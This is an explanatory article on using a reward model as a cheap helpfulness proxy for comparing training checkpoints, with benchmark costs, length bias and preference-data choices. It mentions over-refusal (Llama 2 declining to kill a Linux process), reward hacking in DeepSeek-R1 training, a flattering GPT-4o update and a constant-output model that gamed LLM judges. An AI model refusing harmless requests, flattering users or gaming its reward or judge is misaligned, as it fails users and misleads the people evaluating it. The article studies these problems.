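# Using a reward model trained on ranked responses as a cheap measure of helpfulness during training

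## The problem and the basic idea

A reward model is a language model altered to read a prompt and a response and return a single number. Developers train it on comparisons between responses, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. They usually use it to train chat models. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since scoring an answer takes little compute, some teams also average the reward model's scores over the answers of a chat model still in training and use the average as a rough measure of helpfulness.

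Suppose a team has a chat model that works well and wants to make it safer. The team fine-tunes it on dangerous requests paired with good refusals and saves a copy every 50 steps, which gives 20 copies after 1,000 steps. During training, the model may also begin to refuse harmless requests, a problem for which chat models of 2023 were notorious. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and Meta's Llama 2 Chat declines to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert partly blames system prompts and the developers' data guidelines, so training alone does not explain the problem. Still, the team wants to know during the run which copy first shows it.

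Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because, as *Llama 2* (2023) explains, the two goals sometimes trade off and a single reward model can struggle with both. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that includes a helpfulness score in the reward. A response earns a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful, and a definite safety violation earns zero. Training this way gives a team a helpfulness score at every step. A team that trains only for refusals, or for some other narrow goal, needs a separate way to measure helpfulness.

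The obvious way to measure helpfulness is with a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, in which a strong language model compares the new model's answers with reference answers. That works, but every comparison costs money. *RRC* (2026), a study of reward design, saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and chose among the copies by running the AlpacaEval 2 procedure on 500 validation prompts. At that rate, the safety team's 20 copies would need at least 10,000 judgments, and the team would have to pay for a new set with each training run.

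### From rankings to a score

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and each saved copy a checkpoint. Preference data record how a person or a language model ranked several responses to the same prompt. In the cheap version of the method, a stronger language model, called the ranker, ranks the responses before the reward model is trained. A judge is also a language model that compares responses, and it may be the same model as the ranker. But the judge grades the policy's responses at evaluation time, so running it adds expense at every checkpoint.

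The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect prompts of the kind that users send.
2. Get several responses to each prompt and have the ranker order them, or take a public collection of ranked responses such as Nectar.
3. Train a reward model on the rankings.
4. At each checkpoint, let the policy answer a fixed set of prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and take the average. This average is the proxy score.

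The ranker is paid only once, in step 2. Only step 4 repeats, and it needs no judge. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) ran a loop of this kind with an existing public reward model. Every 25 training steps, they scored 32 responses to each of 128 fixed prompts, for a total of 4,096 scores per checkpoint and about 74,000 over a run of 450 steps. Buying that many judge comparisons would be hard to justify as an expense for monitoring one run of a one-billion-parameter model.

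Step 3 usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For example, a prompt might ask how to stop a frozen program. Response A gives the right command and scores 2.0, while response B is a refusal and scores 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82, so the ranker should prefer A about 82 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the probability, unchanged.

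Training on rankings uses only the differences between scores, Lambert points out, so it leaves a constant undetermined for every prompt (the prompt offset). A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean two units of helpfulness, and a negative score does not necessarily mean the answer is bad. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a small Llama model and a larger Qwen model went through the same standard training and were scored by the same reward model on the same 250 new prompts. The Llama model averaged −1.1 and the Qwen model 13.2. Neither average is enough to judge whether the answers were good, but the gap between them is informative because both include the same offsets, which cancel. The offsets also cancel when comparing two checkpoints of one policy, which is why the prompts are kept fixed.

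### Three uses of one reward model

How far to trust a proxy score depends on what else the reward model is doing.

The reward model's score may serve as the training signal. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, followed something close to the recipe above. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, kept 66,000 clear-cut pairs, and trained a reward model on them to supply the helpfulness reward for the new policy. They used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. They found that with more steps, the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's flaws (reward hacking).

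The reward model can instead be a passive monitor, whose scores don't affect training. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) is a small example. It used a ready-made reward model to score answers from four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model: the original, two versions fine-tuned by different methods, and one fine-tuned by both. The researchers preferred this to asking ChatGPT for ratings, partly because it scales better. The safety team in the opening case wants to use a reward model in the same way.

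Using the score to choose a checkpoint falls between monitoring the score and training the model to maximize it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) picked the best checkpoint and settings for each training method by mean reward on validation prompts, and evaluated only those on AlpacaEval 2. Among checkpoints whose rewards were statistically close to the best, it narrowed the list using a reward corrected for response length. This precaution makes sense because choosing the highest score is itself a mild form of optimization. The top-scoring checkpoint may be the most helpful, but it may also have scored well by chance or because it suits some quirk of the reward model. This probably does little harm with 20 checkpoints, but could do more with hundreds of runs. A team that restarts training whenever the score dips is also selecting on it, even if they consider the score a passive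 monitor.

Li and colleagues used one reward model to train the policy, choose the checkpoint and measure the result. They then brought in a separate judge, DeepSeek-v4 Pro. By the reward model's scores, their new training method beat the standard one on 78% of 250 prompts when each method submitted its best of 128 responses. The judge preferred the new method on 61%. Against a stronger variant of the standard method, the figures were 63% and 54%, and a 54% win rate on 250 prompts could be due to chance. The judge still favored the new method in both comparisons, but by much smaller margins. Exploitation of the reward model may not explain all of that drop, because noise in the judge pulls any win rate toward 50%. But the 78% was not independent evidence, because the same reward model had supervised the training.

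The uses also require different strengths. A training signal has to order single responses correctly, but a monitor only has to order whole checkpoints, so it can get many single responses wrong as long as the errors average out rather than all leaning the same way. For this reason, LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a test suite for reward models, reports both accuracy on pairs of responses, which may suit training better, and rank correlation across models, which may suit evaluation better. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy is not necessarily the best monitor.

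### Overfitting and overoptimization

Two different faults can make a proxy score misleading, and people often confuse them.

A reward model overfits when it fits its training examples better than new examples of the same kind. If the safety team scores its checkpoints on prompts from the reward model's training data, the scores may partly reflect details the reward model memorized from those prompts and their ranked responses. Using new prompts avoids this problem and shows how the reward model behaves on material it has not trained on, though it does not improve the reward model itself.

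Overoptimization occurs when the policy keeps gaining proxy score from the reward model while the quality that the score stands for stalls or falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while quality as people would rate it improves for a time and then often declines. For example, if a reward model adds a little to the score of any long, confident answer, the policy learns to write such answers. Its proxy score then rises as much on 500 new prompts as on the old ones, because the bonus applies to every prompt. Lambert makes the same point in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, where he says that with overoptimization the score improves on the validation set as well, and the problem is in the metric.

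The DeepSeek-R1 work contains a real example, or close to one. As the helpfulness reward rose during training, performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. Guo and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, though the plot shows a loss in coding that the helpfulness score did not reflect, which is not quite the same as a loss of helpfulness. A limited amount of training on the preference reward seems to have done more good than harm. Over the final stage, which included the 400 steps that used this reward, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 62% to 88%.

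A better-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because it flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. By Lambert's account, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in the trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers reported that it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and adding more prompts to the existing tests would not have measured it.

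The boundary between overfitting and overoptimization is less clear than the definitions suggest. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write of policies that "overfit to the reward function", and the phrase is partly apt. As the policy changes, its responses drift away from the ones in the reward model's training data, and the reward model fails to generalize across responses rather than prompts. Fresh prompts alone would not fix this, but collecting preferences on the newest policy's own responses and retraining the reward model might. Wolf and colleagues tried four rounds of this in a simulation, with a large reward model standing in for human raters. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth under every design they used. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, so the sizes of these effects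 may not carry over to large models.

When the reward model is used only to monitor training, the policy is not trained against its score, so overfitting is probably the first problem to rule out. Overoptimization becomes the larger worry once the reward model also supplies the training signal.

### A metric under another name

People have been building automatic measures of text quality for decades, mostly for translation and summarization, and have already met many of these problems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object. Both take generated text and return a score that should match human preference. Their developers make the same choices about data and run into the same spurious correlations, such as favoring long answers. Yet the two fields rarely cite each other. In a sample of papers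 from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed between them, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. Gehrmann sorted the citations by keywords in titles and abstracts, so these shares are approximate, but the gap is wide.

He also gives an example of the harm the separation can do. Nobody had thought to include a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters as a baseline on a translation benchmark built for reward models. On the hard part of that benchmark, it scored 86% from English into Chinese, while the far larger GPT-4o scored 80%. From Chinese into English, it scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 77%, so the older metric is hardly a general replacement.

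Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. He concludes that reward models and metrics can share methods, but one cannot replace the other. One reason is that metrics tend to measure one well-defined quality, whereas a reward model for training has to cover everything its developer cares about, including proper refusals. This matters to the safety team because a reward model that gives credit for refusals does not cleanly measure helpfulness. Its average score could stay the same while the policy improves on dangerous requests and gets worse on harmless ones. Gehrmann's other reason is Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

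Like any metric, a proxy score for helpfulness needs evidence that it tracks helpfulness. Anyone who sets up such a score, or has to decide whether to believe one, needs to know what a rise or fall in it reliably shows about a checkpoint, and what it cannot show however many prompts are averaged.

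## What AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure, and what they cost

A proxy score usually replaces a run of AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, so its value depends on how good those benchmarks are and how much they cost. Both estimate how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of a fixed older model. Language models do the judging, but researchers have checked their verdicts against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and pick the better reply.

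### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and is also the judge. For each instruction, it reads the baseline answer and the new model's answer in random order and gives a probability that the new model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

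The raw win rate depends heavily on length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. A request for concise answers lowered it to 23%. To remove this effect, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline fixed, it comes down to

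P(new answer preferred) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ)

where logistic is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sum in brackets in place of the score difference. θ is the new model's overall advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation, while tanh flattens the curve so that each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects this particular model. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction after setting the length term to zero. For example, if θ and ψ are zero and the length term is 0.5 on every instruction, the raw win rate is 62% and the length-controlled one is 50%.

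The difficulties γ come from one regression over all the models on the leaderboard and then stay fixed. Estimating θ, φ and ψ for a new checkpoint therefore takes only that checkpoint's own 805 judgments.

After the correction, the same changes in prompting moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only between 42% and 52%. Claude 2.1's score still rose from 25% to 30% when it was asked for detail, though its detailed answers may really have been better.

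If a model's worst answers are also its shortest, the regression can attribute the losses to length, and the correction then removes them. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small lowered it to 12.2%, still about three times the raw rate. A checkpoint that answers some harmless requests with a one-line refusal would produce a similar pattern by accident, so the safety team should probably look at the raw win rate as well as the corrected one.

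### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to avoid easy prompts, which do little to distinguish good models. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. They then had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and problem-solving. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average score, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

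The researchers repeated the selection on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The model ranking from the selected prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes (1 means the same order), compared with 0.46 for the random prompts.

In the first version, v0.1, the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution to the problem, then marks its preference on a five-point scale, so that a large loss counts for more than a small one. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 judgments for 500 prompts. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these into a win rate, and resampling the judgments gives a confidence interval.

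The filter also narrows what the benchmark measures, because it keeps mostly technical problems and removes most casual questions. A policy that began refusing everyday requests for advice might score only slightly lower on Arena-Hard, even though many users would notice.

Arena-Hard v2 has a part with hard prompts and a part with creative writing. Small models do badly on it, so an Arena-Hard score means very little without a version number. *RRC* trained one eight-billion-parameter model in many different ways, and the results ranged from 24% to 41% on AlpacaEval 2, but only from 6% to 11% on Arena-Hard v2. With a range that narrow, noise could easily hide modest differences between checkpoints.

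### Agreement with human votes

The published figures for agreement with Chatbot Arena are high, but they date from 2024 and come from comparisons among very different models. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate and 0.98 for its length-controlled win rate. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so some of it may be due to chance. Li, Chiang and colleagues used 20 highly ranked models and got 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 0.93 for Arena-Hard.

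A benchmark can have a high rank correlation even when it barely separates the models. MT-Bench, an older judged test with 80 questions, reached 0.90 in the same comparison of 20 models, but its confidence intervals overlapped for 77% of the pairs, compared with 17% on AlpacaEval 2 and 13% on Arena-Hard. Separation matters most when models are of similar quality, such as checkpoints from a single training run, the example Li, Chiang and colleagues give. A benchmark that reliably ranks GPT-4 above a small open model from 2023 may still be unable to rank the checkpoints from steps 400 and 450.

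Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its visitors may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. Raters working under detailed guidelines seem to behave differently. *HelpSteer2* (2024), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, had at least three people rate each response. After quality checks removed about half of the annotations, helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.08 with response length and 0.94 with correctness. Correlations within one dataset aren't directly comparable with a change in win rate, but these suggest that measured "human preference" depends a good deal on whom researchers ask and how.

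So even a proxy score that tracked AlpacaEval 2 perfectly would predict only the judge's choices. Those predict website visitors' choices, which are a rough guide to whether an answer helped.

### Style and other shortcuts

Arena-Hard also favored longer answers. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They then added style control, which includes answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists as variables in the Bradley–Terry fit. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. After they also removed style effects from the human votes, the two corrected rankings had a correlation of 0.99.

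Style control can reorder the top of a leaderboard. On LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page from November 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini ranks first with 92.0 before style control is applied. With style control, it scores 79.3 and falls to fourth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were half as long, rises from third to first. The corrected order may still be wrong, because some of o1-mini's extra length may have been useful and the regression doesn't separate useful length from padding.

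Raw win rates can also exaggerate a training method's gains. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on rankings of several responses and compared the result with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, their best version had a raw win rate of 53%, against 40% for DPO. With length control, the lead nearly disappeared, at 42% against 41%.

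One of their sample answers gives an idea of how this can look to a reader. The question was which Python libraries are best for deep learning. Tang and Feng point out that their model's answer has more detail on pros and cons than DPO's. But two of the six libraries on its list are Theano and CNTK, whose original developers had given up on them years earlier. The list looks thorough, and a beginner who followed it could waste a week. (DPO's answer has a relic too, an interface to the old Caffe framework, though it marks that one as optional.)

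Deliberate cheating can raise scores much further. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 83.0 on Arena-Hard with a "model" that gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every prompt. An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce such a text when the judge isn't used in training, so the result matters more for public leaderboards, but it shows how much a judge's verdict can differ from a person's.

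Tatsu Lab, which developed *AlpacaEval*, recommends it in the documentation for quick evaluations during development, but warns against using it in place of human evaluation for decisions such as whether to release a model. The lab adds that automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy, and that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model might pose.

### Changing the judge

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often keep the old prompts but replace the judge. Tang and Feng used GPT-4.1-mini on both benchmarks. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) used GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard v0.1. A newer judge is probably better, but its scores can't be compared with those from the original judge or from other replacements.

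Tang and Feng ran Arena-Hard a second time with GPT-5-mini as the judge, which shows the size of the effect. SimPO, in the table below, is another established method of training on preference pairs.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Judge: GPT-4.1-mini | Judge: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Tang and Feng's best version | 37.2 | 25.8 |

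With the second judge, the best version's gain over the starting model shrinks from 13.6 points to 4.9, and its clear lead over DPO and SimPO disappears. The confidence intervals extend nearly two points either way, so the second column doesn't show that SimPO is better. On another model, Gemma 2 9B, the order of the methods stayed the same and the gain fell less, from 17.6 points to 12.8.

The first row could mislead a reader checking whether two papers are comparable, because different judges can give the starting model similar scores but produce different estimates of how much training improved it. LMArena lists the same Llama model at 20.6 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, within about three points of both figures here.

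In an earlier test, Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three different judges and got the same order each time. Mistral Large scored 46% when it judged itself, against 28% and 33% with the other two judges, but it also gave most of the other models higher scores than those judges did. The five models differed much more from one another than the trained versions in the table do, and neighboring checkpoints would also be close together.

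Judges also differ in how well they match people. Li, Chiang and colleagues scored each judge on every pair of models. A pair counts +1 if the judge and the human votes both separate the two models with confidence and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them but disagree on the order, and 0 if either does not separate them with confidence. On the same Arena-Hard prompts, the average was 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.67 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.66 for Llama 3 70B.

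Scores can also differ because of the evaluation software. The EvalScope evaluation toolkit does not support length control, according to its *AlpacaEval* documentation page. Its users get the raw win rate, which can be many points higher for a model that writes long answers. A score can be interpreted only if it is reported with the benchmark version, judge, baseline and kind of correction. Within one project, an easy remedy is to use the same judge for every checkpoint.

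### The price of judging

LMSYS (April 2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported that evaluating one model cost $25 with Arena-Hard and $10 with AlpacaEval 2. Li, Chiang and colleagues later reported $20 and $10, respectively. Judge prices have changed since, so counting tokens, the word fragments providers charge for, is more useful.

An AlpacaEval prompt averages 165 characters, or about 40 tokens. The baseline answer has about 500 tokens, and the new model's answer may be about as long. With the judge's instructions, one comparison takes roughly 1,200 tokens. An Arena-Hard call is longer because the judge also writes its own solution, and 2,500 tokens is a reasonable guess. The table applies these figures to a project with four training runs and 50 checkpoints in each. It uses two prices per million tokens, $10, which is what GPT-4 Turbo cost in 2024, and $1, which is close to the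 $0.90 that Li, Chiang and colleagues quote for Llama 3 70B in October 2024.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls per checkpoint | 805 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per checkpoint | about 1 million | about 2.5 million |
| Tokens for 200 checkpoints | 200 million | 500 million |
| Cost at $10 per million tokens | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost at $1 per million tokens | $200 | $500 |

The cost of using any other judge can be estimated by multiplying the token counts by its current price. The calculation uses the same price for input and output tokens, but providers usually charge more for output, which would raise the Arena-Hard figures more than the AlpacaEval ones. A judge that reasons at length before answering could cost several times as much.

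A proxy score saves only on judging, because the policy has to answer the prompts under either method. At 500 tokens an answer, the 805 AlpacaEval instructions require about 400,000 generated tokens per checkpoint. The reward model then has to process all of them, which takes little extra compute.

Collecting rankings to train the reward model also costs money. Suppose a team wants rankings for 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Ranking all four responses in one call would take about 2,500 tokens per prompt, or 50 million in total. If the ranker costs the same per token as the judge, the rankings would cost as much as 50 AlpacaEval evaluations. The team in the table would have saved money overall after the first of its four runs, not counting the work of training and checking the reward model. Using a public set of rankings or a ready-made reward model removes most of this cost.

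If the judge costs $10 per million tokens, a project with 200 checkpoints has a fair reason to look for a substitute. At $1, judging every checkpoint on both benchmarks costs $700, which is probably less than the team would pay an engineer to spend a few days building and testing a reward model. A cheaper judge may be worse, though. Llama 3 70B was cheap in 2024 and agreed with human votes much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did. Newer cheap judges are probably better, but they can still disagree about close competitors, as the two judges of Llama 3 8B showed.

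Besides saving money, a team that runs a reward model on its own machines can call it as often as it likes and doesn't have to send answers to another company. It can also keep the same reward model for years, whereas a provider may withdraw a judge halfway through a project. The saving grows if the team scores several responses to each prompt or measures helpfulness every few steps. But a team with a single run of 20 checkpoints could evaluate them all on AlpacaEval 2 for about $20 with a judge at the lower price, or for less by judging only some of the prompts. If that team doesn't already have a suitable reward model, it has little reason to train one.

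## Collecting prompts and having a stronger model rank the responses

A proxy score can reflect only the preferences the reward model learned from its data, so a team makes many of the important choices before training begins. Nectar, the public collection mentioned earlier, is a useful example because any team could copy its method. Researchers at Berkeley released it in November 2023 with Starling-7B, a chat model they had trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 chat prompts, each with seven responses ranked by GPT-4.

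It is safer to think of Nectar as 183,000 judgments than as about 3.8 million independent pairs. Each judgment ranks seven responses, which form 21 pairs (7 × 6 / 2), so if GPT-4 mistakenly puts the best response last, six pairs are wrong at once. The judgments are also getting old, since the team's Berkeley-Nest page shows the last update in March 2024.

Three other public datasets use different methods. *UltraFeedback* (2023) also used GPT-4, but to grade responses rather than rank them. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built HelpSteer2 with human raters, and its successor, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also relies on them.

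| | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Source of labels | Form of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 183,000 | 7 | GPT-4 | One ranking |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 | 4 | GPT-4 | Grades for several qualities |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 2 | At least three people | Grades from 0 to 4 for five qualities |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 2 | Three to five people | Which response is better, and by how much |

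### Choosing the prompts

Nectar's prompts come from six older collections, which *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) lists. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain real conversations with chatbots. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Evol-Instruct contains instructions that a language model rewrote to make them harder. Flan contains academic language tasks phrased as instructions. The sixth, UltraFeedback, is itself a mixture of datasets.

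Real conversations are the natural source of prompts for measuring helpfulness to users, but a random sample of them is repetitive. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, sorted them into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. They also had a model grade each prompt's complexity and gave the hardest level double weight. This method works well for training a reward model, which requires many kinds of request. An average over rare, difficult requests may not change when everyday answers get worse, so the method is less suitable for the fixed set of prompts used to compute the proxy score, which a team can sample differently.

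The HelpSteer2 raters had no expertise in programming, so the researchers removed prompts with code. The dataset therefore contains little code, and a reward model trained only on it is a poor choice for a team whose users mostly ask about code.

Prompts also become outdated. ShareGPT's conversations date from before April 2023, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that users of the weaker models of that time kept their requests simple, at least in languages other than English. They took their general and science prompts from WildChat, which runs to April 2024 but is now old too. Recent conversations from a team's own users, if the team has permission to use them, are probably better than any public set.

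Mixing prompt collections can create duplicates. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), UltraFeedback draws on ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and Flan, all of which Nectar also uses directly, so the same prompt could easily enter Nectar twice.

UltraFeedback also includes questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues report how well a reward model trained on Nectar does on TruthfulQA. Unless they removed those questions from Nectar first, the reward model may have trained on some of the questions used to test it. The same could happen with Arena-Hard, whose prompts came from Chatbot Arena, because LMSYS-Chat-1M includes Chatbot Arena conversations.

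A team should compare its prompts with one another and with every benchmark it plans to use. After differences in case and spacing are removed, exact matching finds plain copies. Searching for long shared runs of words finds most edited copies.

### Choosing the responses

Nectar's responses come from GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, among others. UltraFeedback drew four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 models.

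Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested how much the choice of response pairs matters. They collected responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 models, used different methods to select one pair per prompt, and trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. They then scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score.

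| How they chose the pair | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No reward-model training | 0.29 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen models | 0.39 |
| Two responses that both looked strong | 0.51–0.52 |
| At random | 0.57 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to a judge | 0.61 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality, by a running estimate | 0.63 |

The Qwen method always labels the large model's response as the better one, without using a judge. When Melikidze and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune a chat model directly, this method gave the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2. But the same pairs produced by far the worst of the reward models trained, which they attribute to a lack of variety. I suspect that, because the responses came from only two models, the reward model may have learned to recognize which model wrote a response instead of how good it was, which would be simple to test. Whatever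 the reason, how well a dataset trains chat models is a poor guide to how well it trains a reward model.

Reward models also needed more data than chat models. About 40,000 well-chosen pairs were enough to match the full original dataset, while chat models did well with 5,000 to 10,000. Careful labeling can reduce the amount needed. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs and reached 88.8% on the first RewardBench, compared with 73.9% when the same model was trained on the much larger HH-RLHF.

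None of these tests involved checkpoints from a single run, and public datasets mostly compare very different models. Adding responses from the policy itself, both from before training and from a trial run, would probably help. The safety team also needs some unnecessary refusals in the data, or the reward model may never learn to rank them below answers. Nectar should already contain a few from Llama 2.

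### Rankings, pairs or grades

Ranking all the responses in one call uses the fewest tokens per pair. If each response is 500 tokens, ranking seven takes 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, including a short explanation. Comparing the 21 pairs separately, at the earlier estimate of 1,200 tokens each, would take about 25,000 tokens, or twice that if the ranker sees every pair in both orders.

Long lists may be harder to rank well. *HAF-RM* (2024) splits eight responses into two groups of four because GPT-3.5 was expected to be less precise when ranking all eight at once. GPT-3.5 ranks each group, then ranks the top two from each group together. This takes three calls and yields only the best two responses, so it is better suited to a team that needs one good pair than to a team that wants a full ranking.

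A ranking also leaves out how far apart the responses are. The top two responses could be nearly equal, or one could be right and the other useless. Grades record this difference and, unlike rankings, put responses to different prompts on the same scale. But a grader may be strict with one response and lenient with the next.

In *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 gave each response an overall grade in a separate call, but gave the detailed grades with all four responses in view. When the researchers added other public data, the detailed grades improved reward-model accuracy by about one point more than the overall grades did. They suggest that seeing the responses together kept GPT-4's standards consistent. The detail itself may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't establish whether grading responses together is better. Melikidze and colleagues graded responses one at a time, after trying several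 set-ups. HelpSteer2's raters graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other, to keep the grades in proportion.

Many users of UltraFeedback discard most of this information. The popular "binarized" version keeps the highest-graded response and a random one of the other three, which leaves one of six possible pairs. That may be enough for fine-tuning a chat model, but a reward model can also use the other pairs.

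For a new dataset, grading four responses in a single call looks like a good compromise. It costs about as much as ranking them, and the team can turn the grades into a ranking later.

### Position bias and inconsistency

Rankers have the same position bias as the judges. In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions by changing only the order of the answers.

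GPT-4 tended to favor the first and second responses in Nectar's lists. According to Devine (2024) in *Are You Sure?*, the Nectar team addressed this by having GPT-4 make pairwise comparisons in random order. Devine adapted the procedure for a dataset in 62 languages, shuffling the responses and telling GPT-4 in what order to comment on them before ranking them.

Shuffling the responses spreads the advantage of a good position evenly over the models, so the reward model doesn't learn to prefer whichever model usually came first. It doesn't make any single ranking more accurate. To find out how many labels the order changed, a team has to rerun some prompts with the order reversed.

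Devine did something similar on a larger scale. He had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rankings, and 20.2% of the bottom ones came last every time. If GPT-4 had ranked at random, a response that came first once would have come first in the other four rankings less than 0.1% of the time, so the rankings contain a good deal of information. But Nectar has only one ranking per prompt, and many of its first places would probably change in a second ranking.

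Devine then trained a chat model on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings, and it beat a model trained on all the prompts in five of six languages. I would hesitate to copy this for a reward model meant to compare checkpoints, because the inconsistent prompts are often the ones whose responses are close in quality, and responses from different checkpoints are close too. Averaging several rankings keeps those prompts and still reduces the noise.

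Newer rankers can still be sensitive to the order of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of several judge models with seven billion parameters. Changing the order moved one model's accuracy from 75.8% to 29.6% on a set of instruction-following tasks. Another model, which the researchers had trained with shuffled responses, stayed stable. Large commercial models are probably steadier than the model whose accuracy shifted, but checking them costs so little that there is no reason to skip it.

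### What the ranker rewards

The ranker's instructions determine which responses count as better. Zhu and colleagues write that their reward model gives its highest score to the response that is "more helpful and less harmful". That is reasonable for training a chat model, but the safety team needs a score that doesn't reward refusing dangerous requests.

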